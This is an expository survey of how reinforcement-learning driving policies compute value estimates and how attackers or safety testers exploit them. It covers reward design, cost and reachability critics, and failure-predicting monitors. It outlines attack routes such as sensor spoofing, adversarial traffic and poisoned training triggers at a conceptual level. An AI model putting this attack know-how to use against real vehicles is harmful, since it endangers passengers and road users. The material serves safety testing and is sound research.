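# Adversarial manipulation of value estimates in reinforcement-learning driving policies

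## Value estimates in driving policies and who can attack them

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software acts, receives a numerical reward for the result, and adjusts itself to collect more reward later. Researchers and companies use this method to train driving policies, the software in automated cars that turns a description of the traffic into steering, braking and acceleration. They do most of this training in simulation because a policy that is still learning crashes often.

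Training a driving policy usually also produces a value estimate, which predicts how much reward the car will collect from its current situation onward. A good estimate is high for a car on a clear road and low for a car about to hit something. An attacker can therefore use it to search for the disturbance that would harm the car most. Safety testers run the same search to find failures before the public encounters them, and engineers may monitor the estimate for warnings of danger. How well these uses work depends on exactly what the estimate measures.

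### Driving as a decision process

Researchers usually write the driving task as a Markov decision process. At each moment the world is in some state s, the policy picks an action a, the world moves to a new state s′, and the car receives a reward r. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the current state and action.

*A Comprehensive Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Autonomous Driving* (Xie and Liu, 2026) uses a small example in which one controlled car has to cross an intersection without traffic lights while four others drive through at constant speed. The state consists of 20 numbers that give the position and velocity of each of the five vehicles. Every quarter of a second, the policy chooses one of nine accelerations between −4 and +4 m/s². The run ends when the car is across, when it comes within half a metre of another vehicle, or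 after 20 seconds.

A discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that lie further in the future. Xie and Liu set it to 0.99 per step, so a reward 20 seconds away counts for about 45% of the same reward now. The value function adds up the discounted rewards that the car can expect from a state onwards:

V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ], starting from s

The action value Q(s,a) is the same expectation when the car takes action a first and then follows its policy. The advantage, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), measures how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. Even in a state with a very low value, braking may have a positive advantage because the other actions are worse.

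The expectation in these formulas implicitly depends on an assumption about how other drivers behave. The example with four cars at constant speed needs no such assumption, but real drivers react. *CounterPlay* (2026), which is about improving driving policies after their main training, therefore models traffic as a game among several agents, each with its own observations and rewards. In such a game, the value of a state depends on how the car and everyone else drive, so the same gap in traffic is worth less when other drivers will close it.

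### What the reward counts

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, publish the complete reward for policies that they trained on a simulated map of Tartu, Estonia. They vary the weights during training to produce a mixture of cautious and reckless drivers, and set them to their maximum for evaluation. The main terms at that maximum are these:

| Event | Reward |
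|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint (one for about every 5 seconds of driving) | +0.25 |
| Hitting another vehicle or the road border at v metres per second | −(1 + 0.1v) |
| Crossing the stop line at a red light | −1 |
| Each 0.1-second step with acceleration above 3 m/s² | −0.01 |
| Each step spent moving along the lane at 2.5 m/s or more | up to +0.00025 |

At these weights, a crash at 10 m/s subtracts 2 points, as much as the car earns from eight waypoints or about 40 seconds of normal progress. The crash also ends the drive, so the car loses any reward it would have earned afterwards. A full second of harsh braking subtracts 0.1 points.

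The value function combines all of this, so a low value can have harmless causes. Xie and Liu's reward penalises departing from a target speed of 5 m/s and being close to other vehicles. Under their weights, a car standing still loses 6 points per step, while a car moving at the target speed with another vehicle 5 metres away loses about 4, so waiting safely can score worse than squeezing past. Some researchers avoid this problem by training a cost critic, an estimator that counts only safety costs such as collisions.

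The scale of the value estimate is also a design choice. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) compares two policies with identical networks, one with a collision weight of 0.5 and the other with a weight of 3.0 and several extra terms for comfort and lane position. A value of −1 would mean different things in the two policies. A value function also omits whatever the reward omits. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations by one of their policies and found that in about 16% of them the car had swung into the oncoming lane to get round the stop line, which spans only the lane entering the junction. Their reward contains no red-light penalty for that manoeuvre, so even a perfectly accurate value function would include no such penalty.

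### How a critic learns

Outside toy problems nobody can compute V exactly. Engineers train a neural network, the critic, to estimate V or Q from experience. The usual method is temporal-difference learning. For each recorded step the training program forms a target out of the reward just received and the critic's own discounted estimate for the next state,

target = r + γV̂(s′),

and then nudges the network so that its estimate V̂(s) moves closer to the target. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in the CARLA driving simulator, describes this as the typical way to update a critic.

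Suppose the critic outputs 1.5 for the current state, with the Tartu reward and γ = 0.99. The car brakes hard for one step, which incurs a penalty of 0.01, and reaches a state for which the critic outputs 1.2. The target is −0.01 + 0.99 × 1.2, or about 1.18, so the update lowers the estimate of 1.5 slightly. If the car had crashed at 10 m/s instead, there would have been no next-state value to add, and the target would have been −2. Over many drives, the crash penalty lowers the estimates for states one step before impact, then for the states before those.

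Because the target contains the critic's own output, the critic's errors can compound. Methods that always take the action with the highest estimated value are especially prone to overestimation, even without an attacker, because the network has often overrated that action. *From Learning to Mastery* (2025), on reinforcement learning with human supervision, points to algorithms that model the whole distribution of returns to curb this overestimation of Q.

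### Does anything in the car read the value?

A value-based policy uses its value estimates to choose every action. The standard example is the deep Q-network (DQN). Xie and Liu's version outputs a Q-value for each of nine accelerations, and the car takes the action with the highest value. Because only the ranking matters, an attacker could raise all nine values by the same amount without affecting the car, but swapping the top two would immediately change how it drives.

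In actor-critic methods, one network, the actor, chooses the actions, and the critic estimates how well the actor's behaviour will turn out. The training program uses the resulting advantages to make good actions more likely. Xie and Liu class these methods as policy-based because the critic is "only used to help the actor learn". Once training ends, an engineer can delete the critic and the car will drive exactly as before. The critic may still be deployed with its output unused, for example when it shares a network body with the actor, as in Sisask and colleagues' models. Interfering with the critic's output during a drive is then harmless, unless a monitor or planner uses it.

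It therefore matters which arrangement real cars use, but little information is public. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes training the company's driver by reinforcement learning in simulation and compressing large models into smaller ones that run in the car. A separate onboard layer verifies the trajectories that the driver proposes. Another system, the "Critic", grades driving logs and flags poor behaviour. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the onboard layer itself incorporates "techniques like Reinforcement Learning", which suggests that something related to this kind of training runs in cars on the road. Waymo does not describe it as a value estimate in either post.

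Other companies disclose less. PlusAI (2026) states that it uses self-play, in which copies of the policy drive among one another, to rehearse traffic negotiations for its trucks. It also states that a safety layer checks candidate trajectories for collisions before the truck commits to one. Mobileye trains its driving policy by self-play too, and its chief executive, Amnon Shashua, claimed in Techtime's *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems* that this was the first full commercial use of the idea. Nothing in these accounts, which come from the firms themselves, suggests that a critic runs in the vehicle.

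*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) applies reinforcement learning only to a small "teacher" policy that receives exact positions from the simulator. A larger "student" learns to copy the teacher's trajectories from images, and the student does the driving. If the teacher was trained with a critic, that critic is not part of the student and affects its driving only through the copied trajectories.

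The closest thing to a value estimate that controls a car is in *RAD-2* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), from Huazhong University and the supplier Horizon Robotics. *RAD-2* generates several candidate trajectories and uses a second network, trained by reinforcement learning, to score each between 0 and 1. The scores decide which trajectory the car prefers. In simulated high-risk scenes, the collision rate was 23%, compared with 53% for a comparable planner without the scorer. The paper also reports tests in real vehicles. The scorer is not a critic in the sense used above, because its training compares the rewards of several simulated drives from the same starting point and uses no temporal-difference target. A score of 0.8 therefore ranks a trajectory but does not predict an amount of reward. This difference hardly matters to an attacker, who can still change the car's path by changing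 the scores.

The word "critic" therefore does not reliably show what a system contains. *Judge, Then Drive* (2026) uses the word for a stage that judges and refines a rough driving action while the car drives.

### Three quantities and three kinds of manipulation

Three different numbers go by the name of "the value" in this field, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

The true value is the total reward the car would collect on average from the current state, against the traffic now around it. It cannot be measured directly. In a simulator, one can approximate it by running the same moment forward many times, but on a road each moment happens only once. The victim is the driving policy under attack or under test. Its critic outputs an estimate of the value that reflects the traffic in the training runs and depends on the car's observations, which may be wrong. The attacker's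 surrogate estimate comes from a separate network, which the attacker trained on observed interactions because they had no access to the victim's critic. This network adds its own errors.

Manipulating the value can mean lowering the true value. Another driver can do this by cutting in front of the car and braking, and an attacker can do it by tricking the car into a bad action in a safe scene. Both leave the people in the car worse off, regardless of what any network outputs.

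Manipulation can also mean making the estimate too high, so that it stays high while the danger grows. Hostile behaviour that training never covered can do this without any tampering with the critic, by lowering the true value without lowering the estimate to match. In Xie and Liu's intersection, every other car holds its speed. If one driver were instead about to accelerate into the controlled car's path, the critic's 20 input numbers at that instant would be the same as for a harmless driver. A critic trained only on harmless drivers must then give the same output, although the true value has dropped.

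Making the estimate too low produces false alarms. If a monitor brakes whenever the value falls, an attacker can stop the car on an empty road or cause a dangerous sudden stop in moving traffic. In a value-based policy, the attacker can lower the Q-value of the correct action until the policy selects a harmful one instead.

A reported drop in value may be a drop in the critic's output, in the output of the attacker's surrogate, or in the reward the car collected. Only a drop in collected reward shows damage directly, and even that may reflect only lost time and comfort, not a collision.

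### What attackers can reach and what they know

*A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Pintor and colleagues, 2021) sorts attackers by their goal, their knowledge of the system and what they can change. An attacker may want to cause a particular wrong action at a particular moment, prevent the policy from ever learning its task, or copy the policy. For value estimates, the attacker's point of access matters most.

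An observation attack slightly changes what the policy observes without changing the real scene, so the car picks an action that would be reasonable in a situation that does not exist. An attacker can do this through the sensors. *Emerging Threats in Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Zou and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes jamming, which degrades a sensor's data, from spoofing, which feeds it false signals, and cites a 2015 experiment that blinded a camera with bright light. Printed stickers can also mislead a camera without any access to the electronics. Simulated attacks often skip the sensors and change the policy's input directly. This favors the attacker when the policy is like the Tartu one, whose input is a list of the 63 nearest objects with their positions and speeds. Someone outside the car would have to deceive the sensors and the object detector to change that list.

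In adversarial traffic attacks, the attacker controls other road users and needs no access to the car. In simulation, these road users usually follow a policy trained to make the victim fail. The victim's observations are accurate, but the traffic it observes is acting against it. An attacker with access to the training data can corrupt the policy or the critic before the car drives, for instance by planting a response to a rare trigger.

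Demontis and colleagues call an attacker "white-box" if they know everything about the system, "black-box" if they know nothing, and "gray-box" if they fall in between. For value estimates, it is enough to call attackers white-box if they have the parameters of the victim's network and black-box if they don't. With the parameters, an attacker can calculate how each input number affects the output and pick the most damaging change directly. Without them, the attacker can build a surrogate from observed behaviour, work out an attack on it, and hope that the attack also works on the victim. Demontis and colleagues consider full knowledge often unrealistic but useful for finding the worst case, and a manufacturer testing its own car does have full knowledge. A thief who copies the software out of an actor-critic car gets every parameter of the policy, but still has to train a value estimate from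 scratch if the manufacturer removed the critic before shipping.

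## Why a low predicted value is read as danger

Attackers looking for a car's weak moments and engineers designing warning systems often assume that a low predicted value means a crash is near. They reason that a collision brings a large penalty and cuts off later reward, so the value should fall as a crash becomes more likely.

Cai, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *VCAT*, rely on this argument when they train a hostile vehicle to lower its victim's estimated value. They assume that the victim gains reward for reaching its goal and loses some for accelerating and colliding, and they treat a low estimate as evidence that the victim is vulnerable. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, describe an earlier robot that used low values defensively, switching to a "reset policy" that returned it to a starting position when a value function dropped below a threshold.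 How reliably a low value indicates danger depends on what the reward includes besides safety.

### When the reading is correct

The argument holds exactly for the reward used in *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2020), which describes a safeguard that takes over from a highway driving policy in an emergency. The car earns the same positive reward r at every step while it is driving and nothing after a collision. Speed and comfort earn nothing, so only a crash can reduce the total.

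Suppose the car crashes after T steps. It has then earned r(1 + γ + … + γ^(T−1)), which equals r(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ). Averaging over the possible futures gives

V(s) = r/(1 − γ) × (1 − E[γ^T])

where γ^T counts as zero in any future without a crash. E[γ^T] grows when a crash becomes more likely or comes sooner, and nothing else in the formula depends on the state. Cao and colleagues add up rewards over a fixed number of future steps instead of an endless drive, but the value still falls for the same reason.

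Even so, their safeguard takes over only if the value of an alternative manoeuvre exceeds that of the current policy by more than a threshold and the car is closer to the vehicle ahead than a conservative distance rule allows. A low value alone does not trigger it, since taking over would gain nothing if every manoeuvre were about equally dangerous.

### Progress and collisions in one number

Most driving rewards also pay for progress. For a fixed policy, the value then splits into two parts:

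V(s) = E[p₀ + γp₁ + γ²p₂ + …] − E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …]

Here p is the reward for progress at each step, including any deductions for discomfort, and c is the collision penalty, which is zero except at the moment of a crash. The split works because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages.

*Closing the Planning-Learning Loop with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Cai and Hsu, 2021) uses such a split in a planner for crowded, unregulated streets. The collision penalty is 1000 × (v² + 0.5), or 36,500 points at the top speed of 6 m/s, whereas the penalty for standing still is 4 points per step. Values therefore change abruptly near collisions, which makes them hard for a network to learn, so Cai and Hsu train the network to output a safe-driving part and a collision part, then recombine them. The separate parts also contain information that is lost in the total.

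To see what gets lost, suppose that a crash costs 20 points and compare three situations:

| Situation | Expected progress | Chance of an imminent crash | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow queue | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Fast road | 10 | 0.2 | 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 6 |
| Red light | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The slow queue and the fast road have the same value, although the car in the queue is safe and the car on the fast road has a one in five chance of crashing. The car at the red light has the lowest value and is in no danger. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever the value fell below 4 would do so at the red light but not on the fast road. An attacker who searched for the lowest value would also pick the red light.

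A larger penalty reduces the problem but does not remove it. The penalty would have to exceed 35 points before the fast road scored below the red light. A difference in expected progress can offset a difference in crash probability equal to the progress difference divided by the penalty. With a penalty of 20, the 7 points of progress between the fast road and the red light can offset a crash risk of 0.35. With a penalty of 1,000, they can offset only 0.007, but a 0.7% chance of crashing is still far too high for a car that meets thousands of situations.

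Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, object to large penalties on related grounds. A designer who adds such a penalty still does not know how likely an accident is. They also think it inappropriate for a chemical plant's return to include the cost of an explosion when human lives are at stake.

Published driving rewards have often set the penalty for crashing far too low. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) used nine of them to compare a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Under seven of the nine, the parked car had the lower undiscounted total reward, and so the lower value, even though the other car was certain to crash. Even under the strictest of the nine, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as the researchers'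 rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American before its reward dropped below that of staying parked. One of the rewards came from a racing game, and all nine date from 2020 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

### Distant crashes and early endings

Because of discounting, a crash further in the future lowers the predicted value less and so gives a weaker warning. With γ = 0.95, the factor that Cai and colleagues use, a penalty 60 steps ahead keeps about 5% of its weight. If a crash is certain to happen then and carries a 20-point penalty, it lowers the present value by less than 1 point. Sixty steps last 6 seconds in the Tartu simulation and 15 seconds at Xie and Liu's intersection.

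The progress a car makes before a crash is discounted less than the crash itself. Suppose one car earns 0.2 points per step for 60 steps and then certainly crashes, while another earns 0.1 points per step indefinitely and never crashes. At γ = 0.95, the car that will crash has a value of about 2.9 and the safe one has a value of 2.0. Raising γ to 0.99 reverses the order, with values of about −1.9 and 10.

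Rewards made up of penalties cause a different problem, because ending the drive stops the losses. *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles* (2019) uses such a reward, a negative weighted sum of penalties for closeness to obstacles, wrong speed, lane changes and acceleration. If a car in a traffic jam loses 1 point per step, waiting indefinitely would lose it 20 points in total at γ = 0.95. A crash that ends the drive with a 10-point penalty would give it a better return.

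Crashing gives a higher return than continuing whenever the crash penalty is smaller than the discounted sum of the penalties for continuing. The value then rises as a car approaches such a crash, and cars waiting safely in the jam have the lowest values. Cai and Hsu's penalties are large enough to prevent this at γ = 0.99, because standing still forever would lose 400 points and even the gentlest crash loses 500.

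### Critics that count only collisions

Some designers keep danger out of the main value estimate. *Increasing the Efficiency of Policy Learning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) compares an image of the car's own route with images of the routes others will probably take, and gives the policy the resulting hazard signal as an extra input. Another option is a cost critic whose only signal is collision.

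Let I(s) be 1 if the car has crashed in state s and 0 otherwise. Let ρ(s) be the probability that the car ever crashes if it continues from s under its policy. If it has already crashed, ρ(s) is 1. Otherwise, its chance of crashing equals the average chance it will have one step later:

ρ(s) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · E[ρ(s′)]

This has the form of a temporal-difference target, so engineers can train the critic with the usual methods. An accurate critic of this kind would output 0 for the queue, 0.2 for the fast road and 0 for the red light.

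Geibel and Wysotzki prove that the expected total cost equals the crash probability if a drive incurs a cost of 1 at most once, a crash ends the drive, and costs are not discounted. Each drive's total is then either 0 or 1, so its expected value is the probability that it is 1. If a simulator instead lets a car scrape along a barrier and adds a cost of 1 at every step of contact, the total is the number of those steps and can exceed 1.

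Training without discounting has a practical weakness. In a drive with no fixed end, a critic that outputs 1 everywhere satisfies the recursion perfectly, so training can settle on a wrong answer. Srinivasan and colleagues add a discount factor, with the aim of limiting how far back from a failure the warning spreads:

Q(s,a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · γ E[Q(s′,a′)]

*MESA* (2021), which is about adapting robots to new conditions, uses the same target. The discount also rules out a constant output of 1, because the right-hand side would then equal γ in every state without a crash. But it makes the correct output E[γ^T], which also appeared in the highway safeguard's value, instead of the crash probability. At γ = 0.95, an output of 0.05 can mean either a 5% chance of crashing immediately or a certain crash about 58 steps away.

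E[γ^T] is still a probability, though of a different event. If the drive has a 1 − γ chance of ending harmlessly at each step, E[γ^T] is the probability that a crash comes first. At γ = 0.95, such a drive lasts 20 steps on average, or only 2 seconds in a simulator with 0.1-second steps. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same random-horizon interpretation for the discounted chance of reaching a safe region.

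An accurate discounted critic's output therefore cannot exceed the overall crash probability. *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) describes another design, the Conservative Safety Critic, which deliberately overestimates the risk as a precaution. An alarm threshold of 0.1 would mean something different for each critic.

The output also depends on which policy generated the training data. If the data include random driving from early in training, a careful action can look dangerous because reckless ones followed it. Srinivasan and colleagues deal with this by collecting the critic's data under a policy that avoids any action whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold. They tested the method on simulated navigation, a four-legged robot and a robotic hand. For driving, *How to Learn from Risk* (2022) trains a risk estimate separately from a utility estimate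 and classifies an action as high-risk when its predicted cost exceeds a threshold.

Crashes are rare, so most training steps give such a critic very little information, and *ScenePilot* (2026) adds an extra signal at every step to stop its risk estimate from drifting. The target also doesn't measure how close a car comes to crashing or how severe a crash is. If a simulated car always passes cyclists with 10 centimetres to spare and never hits one, the correct output is 0, the same as for a car that leaves 2 metres. Similarly, a parking bump counts as much as a motorway pile-up.

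### The smallest safety margin ahead

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, replaces the yes-or-no crash signal with a margin g(s). The margin could be the distance to the nearest vehicle minus half a metre, which is negative in the situations that Xie and Liu count as collisions. The reachability value is the smallest margin on the drive ahead, assuming that the car drives so as to keep this minimum as large as possible. *CrossSafe* (2026), on safety filters for robots, gives the recursion in its simplest form:

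V(s) = min{ g(s), max over a of V(s′) }

If the best available manoeuvre leads through margins of 12, 7, 3, 4 and 9 metres, the value is 3, the smallest of them. Margins do not add up over time, so a long wait at a red light does not lower the value. A negative value means the car will crash whatever it does. *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary bellman operator* (2024) reduces the output to 0 or 1, which still separates safe states from unsafe ones but drops the distances.

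The ordinary value describes the car's actual policy in average traffic, whereas the reachability value describes the best possible driving, and many versions also assume the worst possible behaviour from other road users, within stated limits. A positive reachability value therefore shows that an escape exists, but the installed policy may not take it. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, instead estimate the safety value of a given policy. They note that the states from which one policy stays safe are in general only a subset of those from which some policy could stay safe.

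Engineers can calculate reachability values exactly only for small problems. According to Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, the traditional grid calculation has worked in practice with at most six state variables, because the computation required grows exponentially with the number of variables. Even Xie and Liu's small intersection has 20. Neural networks trained to estimate the values have handled more than 100, but their estimates are only approximate, so the original safety guarantee no longer follows automatically.

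The learned versions also rarely included an adversary. Ganai and colleagues list seven methods that learn without a model of the dynamics; five assume fully predictable dynamics, and none includes adversarial disturbances. Rao and colleagues have since trained with such disturbances on standard simulated control tasks and report almost no safety violations in testing. Their method combines safety and task performance into a joint value, roughly the smaller of the two. A low joint value can therefore still reflect poor progress rather than danger, as in the red-light example.

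Learned reachability values usually need discounting too. *λ-Reachability* (2026), on humanoid robots, explains that the undiscounted recursion is not a contraction, meaning that repeated updates do not necessarily bring different estimates closer together. It credits the standard remedy to Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*:

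V(s) = (1 − γ) g(s) + γ min{ g(s), max over a of V(s′) }

γ is again the chance that the drive continues, and the discounted value approaches the original value as γ approaches 1. At smaller γ, its sign can be wrong. Suppose the margin shrinks by 1 metre per step whatever the car does, and the drive ends in a crash at a margin of −1. The exact value is −1 throughout. At γ = 0.95, the discounted value is about −0.03 when the margin is 5 metres but +0.27 when it is 6 metres, so at 6 metres the unavoidable crash looks avoidable. At γ = 0.99, the same error begins at 13 metres.

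*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) uses a discounted recursion for cars and relies on the result that this recursion approaches the exact one as γ approaches 1. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) criticises some discounted formulations for altering the original meaning and proposes one that keeps the boundary at zero.

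### Keeping the worst outcomes in view

A distributional critic predicts the whole spread of possible returns from a state, not just their average. In the earlier example, the return on the fast road might be 10 in 80% of futures and −10 in the other 20%, while the return in the slow queue is always 6. Both average 6, but their spreads are very different.

A common summary of the bad end is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes. *Minimizing Safety Interference for Safe and Comfortable Automated Driving* (2021) writes it as

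CVaR_α = E[Z | Z ≤ F⁻¹(α)]

where Z is the return and F⁻¹(α) is the level below which a fraction α of returns fall. *RACER* (2024), on fast off-road driving with a real robot, computes it from a list of possible returns and their probabilities, starting with the worst return and stopping once the chosen fraction is complete. With α = 0.2, the fast road scores −10, the queue 6 and the red light 3. The fast road now stands out, but the red light still scores below the queue because the return still includes progress.

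The choice of α matters most for rare crashes. If the fast road had a crash chance of 0.1%, its CVaR at α = 0.05 would be 9.6, barely below the 10 points of a safe drive. A smaller α would give the crash more weight, but the estimate would then depend on outcomes that were rare in the critic's training. *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019) reports better results in simulated driving with a smaller α. *Minimizing Safety Interference for Safe and Comfortable Automated Driving* draws α at random for each training drive, so one network learns many levels of caution. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) trains several distributional critics and picks the action with the highest CVaR.

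Choosing actions by a low quantile of the predicted return does not reduce every kind of crash. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration* (2019) compared this method with choosing by the mean in CARLA. The low-quantile agent was safer on almost every measure, but it hit other cars more often, with about half the impact. One possible reason is that a low quantile of the return combines collisions with everything else in the reward, so a gentle collision may rank no worse than a very slow trip.

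## How well value estimates predict collisions

The better a value estimate predicts what later happens to the car, the more useful it is as a warning. It can predict well in one respect and badly in another, so four properties need separate tests.

A value estimate ranks states well if it puts dangerous states below safe ones. Researchers often measure this by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen safe case gets a better score than a randomly chosen dangerous one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A monitor is well calibrated if its crash probabilities match how often crashes happen. For example, about 10% of the states to which it assigns a 10% chance of a crash should lead to one. A value in reward points has no calibration in this sense until an engineer has recorded how often cars crash at each level of it. Warning time is the gap between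 the alarm and the impact, which must leave the car room to brake or swerve. An estimate that works in its training traffic may fail in unfamiliar traffic, where other road users behave differently.

A monitor can be perfectly calibrated but useless for telling states apart if it gives every state the average crash rate. It can also rank states perfectly but understate the danger, for example by outputting half of each true crash probability.

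### False alarms when collisions are rare

Suppose one drive in 1,000 ends in a collision, and an alarm sounds in 90% of those drives and in 5% of the safe ones. Out of 100,000 drives, 100 end in a collision, and the alarm sounds in 90 of them. It also sounds in 5% of the other 99,900 drives, giving 4,995 false alarms. Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms, or about 1.8%, are correct.

The same alarm looks very different when collisions are more or less common:

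| Drives that end in a collision | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95% |
| 1 in 17 | 53% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.02% |

Engineers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5% to about 0.09% for half of the alarms to be correct at one collision in 1,000. Whether they need to depends on how the car responds. Slowing down slightly 50 times for every real danger may be acceptable, but 50 emergency stops in moving traffic would cause accidents. Collisions are usually far more frequent in experiments than on real roads, because researchers would otherwise wait too long for results. The precision measured in these experiments therefore does not apply to real roads.

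### A highway monitor that reads Q-values

*SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) presents a monitor that predicts failures from Q-values and tests it on a simulated three-lane highway, among other tasks. The driving policy was a DQN that could move left, move right, accelerate, brake or carry on. The monitor receives only the five Q-values at each step and no information about the road. It learns from recorded drives which patterns of Q-values tend to come before a crash, with no built-in assumption that low values are dangerous.

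The monitor first divides each Q-value by 0.2 and rounds up. States with the same five rounded numbers form one group, which reduced 115,730 recorded states to 136 groups. During a drive, the monitor keeps a checklist of the groups the car has passed through so far. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, turns the checklist into a probability that the drive will end in a collision. Zolfagharian and colleagues trained the forest on 4,000 drives, 222 of which ended in a collision. The monitor raises an alarm when the upper end of a 95% confidence interval around the predicted probability reaches 50%.

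In one example, the car moved into the right lane and sped up towards a slower vehicle. The predicted probability began to rise at step 12 and passed 50% at step 14, before the two vehicles collided.

Of 1,000 test drives, 59 ended in a collision. The monitor predicted 40 of these and raised 46 false alarms, so slightly under half of its alarms were correct. The paper gives a precision of 96.3% for the highway, but this figure is an average over safe and unsafe drives, weighted by how common each is, and 94% of the drives were safe. Recall averaged the same way was 96.6%, while a monitor that never sounded an alarm would have scored 94.1%. If only one drive in 1,000 ended in a collision, about 1.4% of alarms would be correct at the same hit rate and false alarm rate.

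The monitor gave only about three steps of warning on average, raising the alarm at step 4, and one step in the worst case. The collisions it predicted therefore happened around step 7 on average, but the 96.3% figure covers its performance from step 10 onwards, when many of those drives were already over. A version that counted how often the car had visited each group gave almost one more step of warning, but also 67 false alarms.

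The same method predicted every failure on two simpler tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and driving an underpowered car up a hill. There were 99 failures in one task and 132 in the other. Neither task involves other road users.

These tests do not measure calibration, such as whether half of the drives with a predicted crash probability of 50% end in a crash. The confidence interval does not measure it either, because it reflects only how much the trees disagree, and trees trained on the same drives can agree on a wrong prediction.

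### Predicting the outcome before the drive

*From Attacks to Curricula* (Mei, Nie and colleagues, 2026) uses Q-values to predict, without running the simulation, whether a policy will succeed in a traffic scenario. The goal is to train the policy on scenarios it is likely to fail, which change as it learns. The scenarios last 9 seconds and come from recorded Waymo traffic, with some vehicles altered to behave aggressively.

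The policy has twin critics, two networks that estimate Q separately. To assess a scenario, the predictor uses 20 moments from a drive through it by an earlier version of the policy. These include the moments with the shortest time-to-collision, which is the time until impact if the vehicles continue as they are. For each moment, the current policy selects an action and its twin critics score it.

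Mei and colleagues distrust these scores because a policy's own Q-values tend to be too high early in training. They therefore also score the same actions with the twin critics of two trained expert policies, which makes six Q-values per moment. A neural network trained on the outcomes of recorded drives then predicts the probability of success from the Q-values, their summary statistics, the actions and a "behavioral fingerprint", which lists the policy's steering and acceleration in 149 standard situations.

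The table compares the full predictor with raw Q-values and with versions that lack some of the inputs. The last column gives the share of real failures among the 10% of cases that each method rated most likely to fail.

| Method | AUC | Best accuracy | Real failures in the riskiest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Q only | 0.655 | 63.6% | 76.2% |
| Minimum Q only | 0.674 | 65.4% | 79.6% |
| Full predictor | 0.786 | 72.9% | 88.5% |
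| Without the policy's own critics | 0.773 | 71.4% | 85.8% |
| Without the expert critics | 0.777 | 71.8% | 86.3% |
| Without the sequence of Q-values | 0.754 | 69.7% | 86.5% |
| Without the Q-value statistics | 0.752 | 69.8% | 83.6% |
| Without the fingerprint | 0.781 | 72.8% | 87.4% |

Raw Q-values carry some information about the outcome. A random success has a higher minimum Q than a random failure about two times in three. Most of the improvement over this seems to come from training on recorded outcomes, since even a version with a much simpler network reached an AUC of 0.769.

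The expert critics, which were meant to correct for overestimation, add only 0.009 to the AUC. Removing the policy's own critics instead of the expert ones lowers it by 0.013, so the two sets of scores largely duplicate each other. The paper gives one figure for each version and no measure of variation, and differences this small may be due to chance.

Failures were common in these data. The weakest baseline's best accuracy was 57.5%. Always guessing the more common outcome would be right as often as that outcome occurred, so neither outcome can have been much more common than the other. The 88.5% in the last column would fall steeply if failures were as rare as collisions on real roads. The predictor also estimates success in the whole scenario, and a car can fail without hitting anything.

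The predictor needs a recording of an earlier drive through the same scenario, so it cannot warn a car on the road. It was still accurate enough to help with training. In ordinary test scenarios, policies trained on scenarios that the predictor selected had a crash rate of 11.8%, compared with 14.8% for policies trained on randomly selected ones, although results varied by about 2 percentage points between training runs.

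Average performance is much easier to predict than a single outcome. A simple network given only the fingerprint predicted the average success rates of 146 policies with a typical error of 2.2 percentage points.

### Large gaps between actions

Q-values can also be compared within a single state. Some researchers call a state critical if one action is far better than the rest, because a mistake there would have serious consequences.

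Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023), in *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, used this idea to search for collisions on a simulated highway. They tested a DQN policy with the same five actions as the one above. Their search program controlled the eight vehicles nearest the car and looked for combinations of manoeuvres that led to a collision. At each step before the collision, the program received a reward equal to

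max over a of Q(s,a) − average over a of Q(s,a)

This measure is the gap between the best action's Q-value and the average Q-value, although the paper sometimes calls it the variance of the Q-values. For comparison, another search used a simple reward based on the distance to the vehicle ahead.

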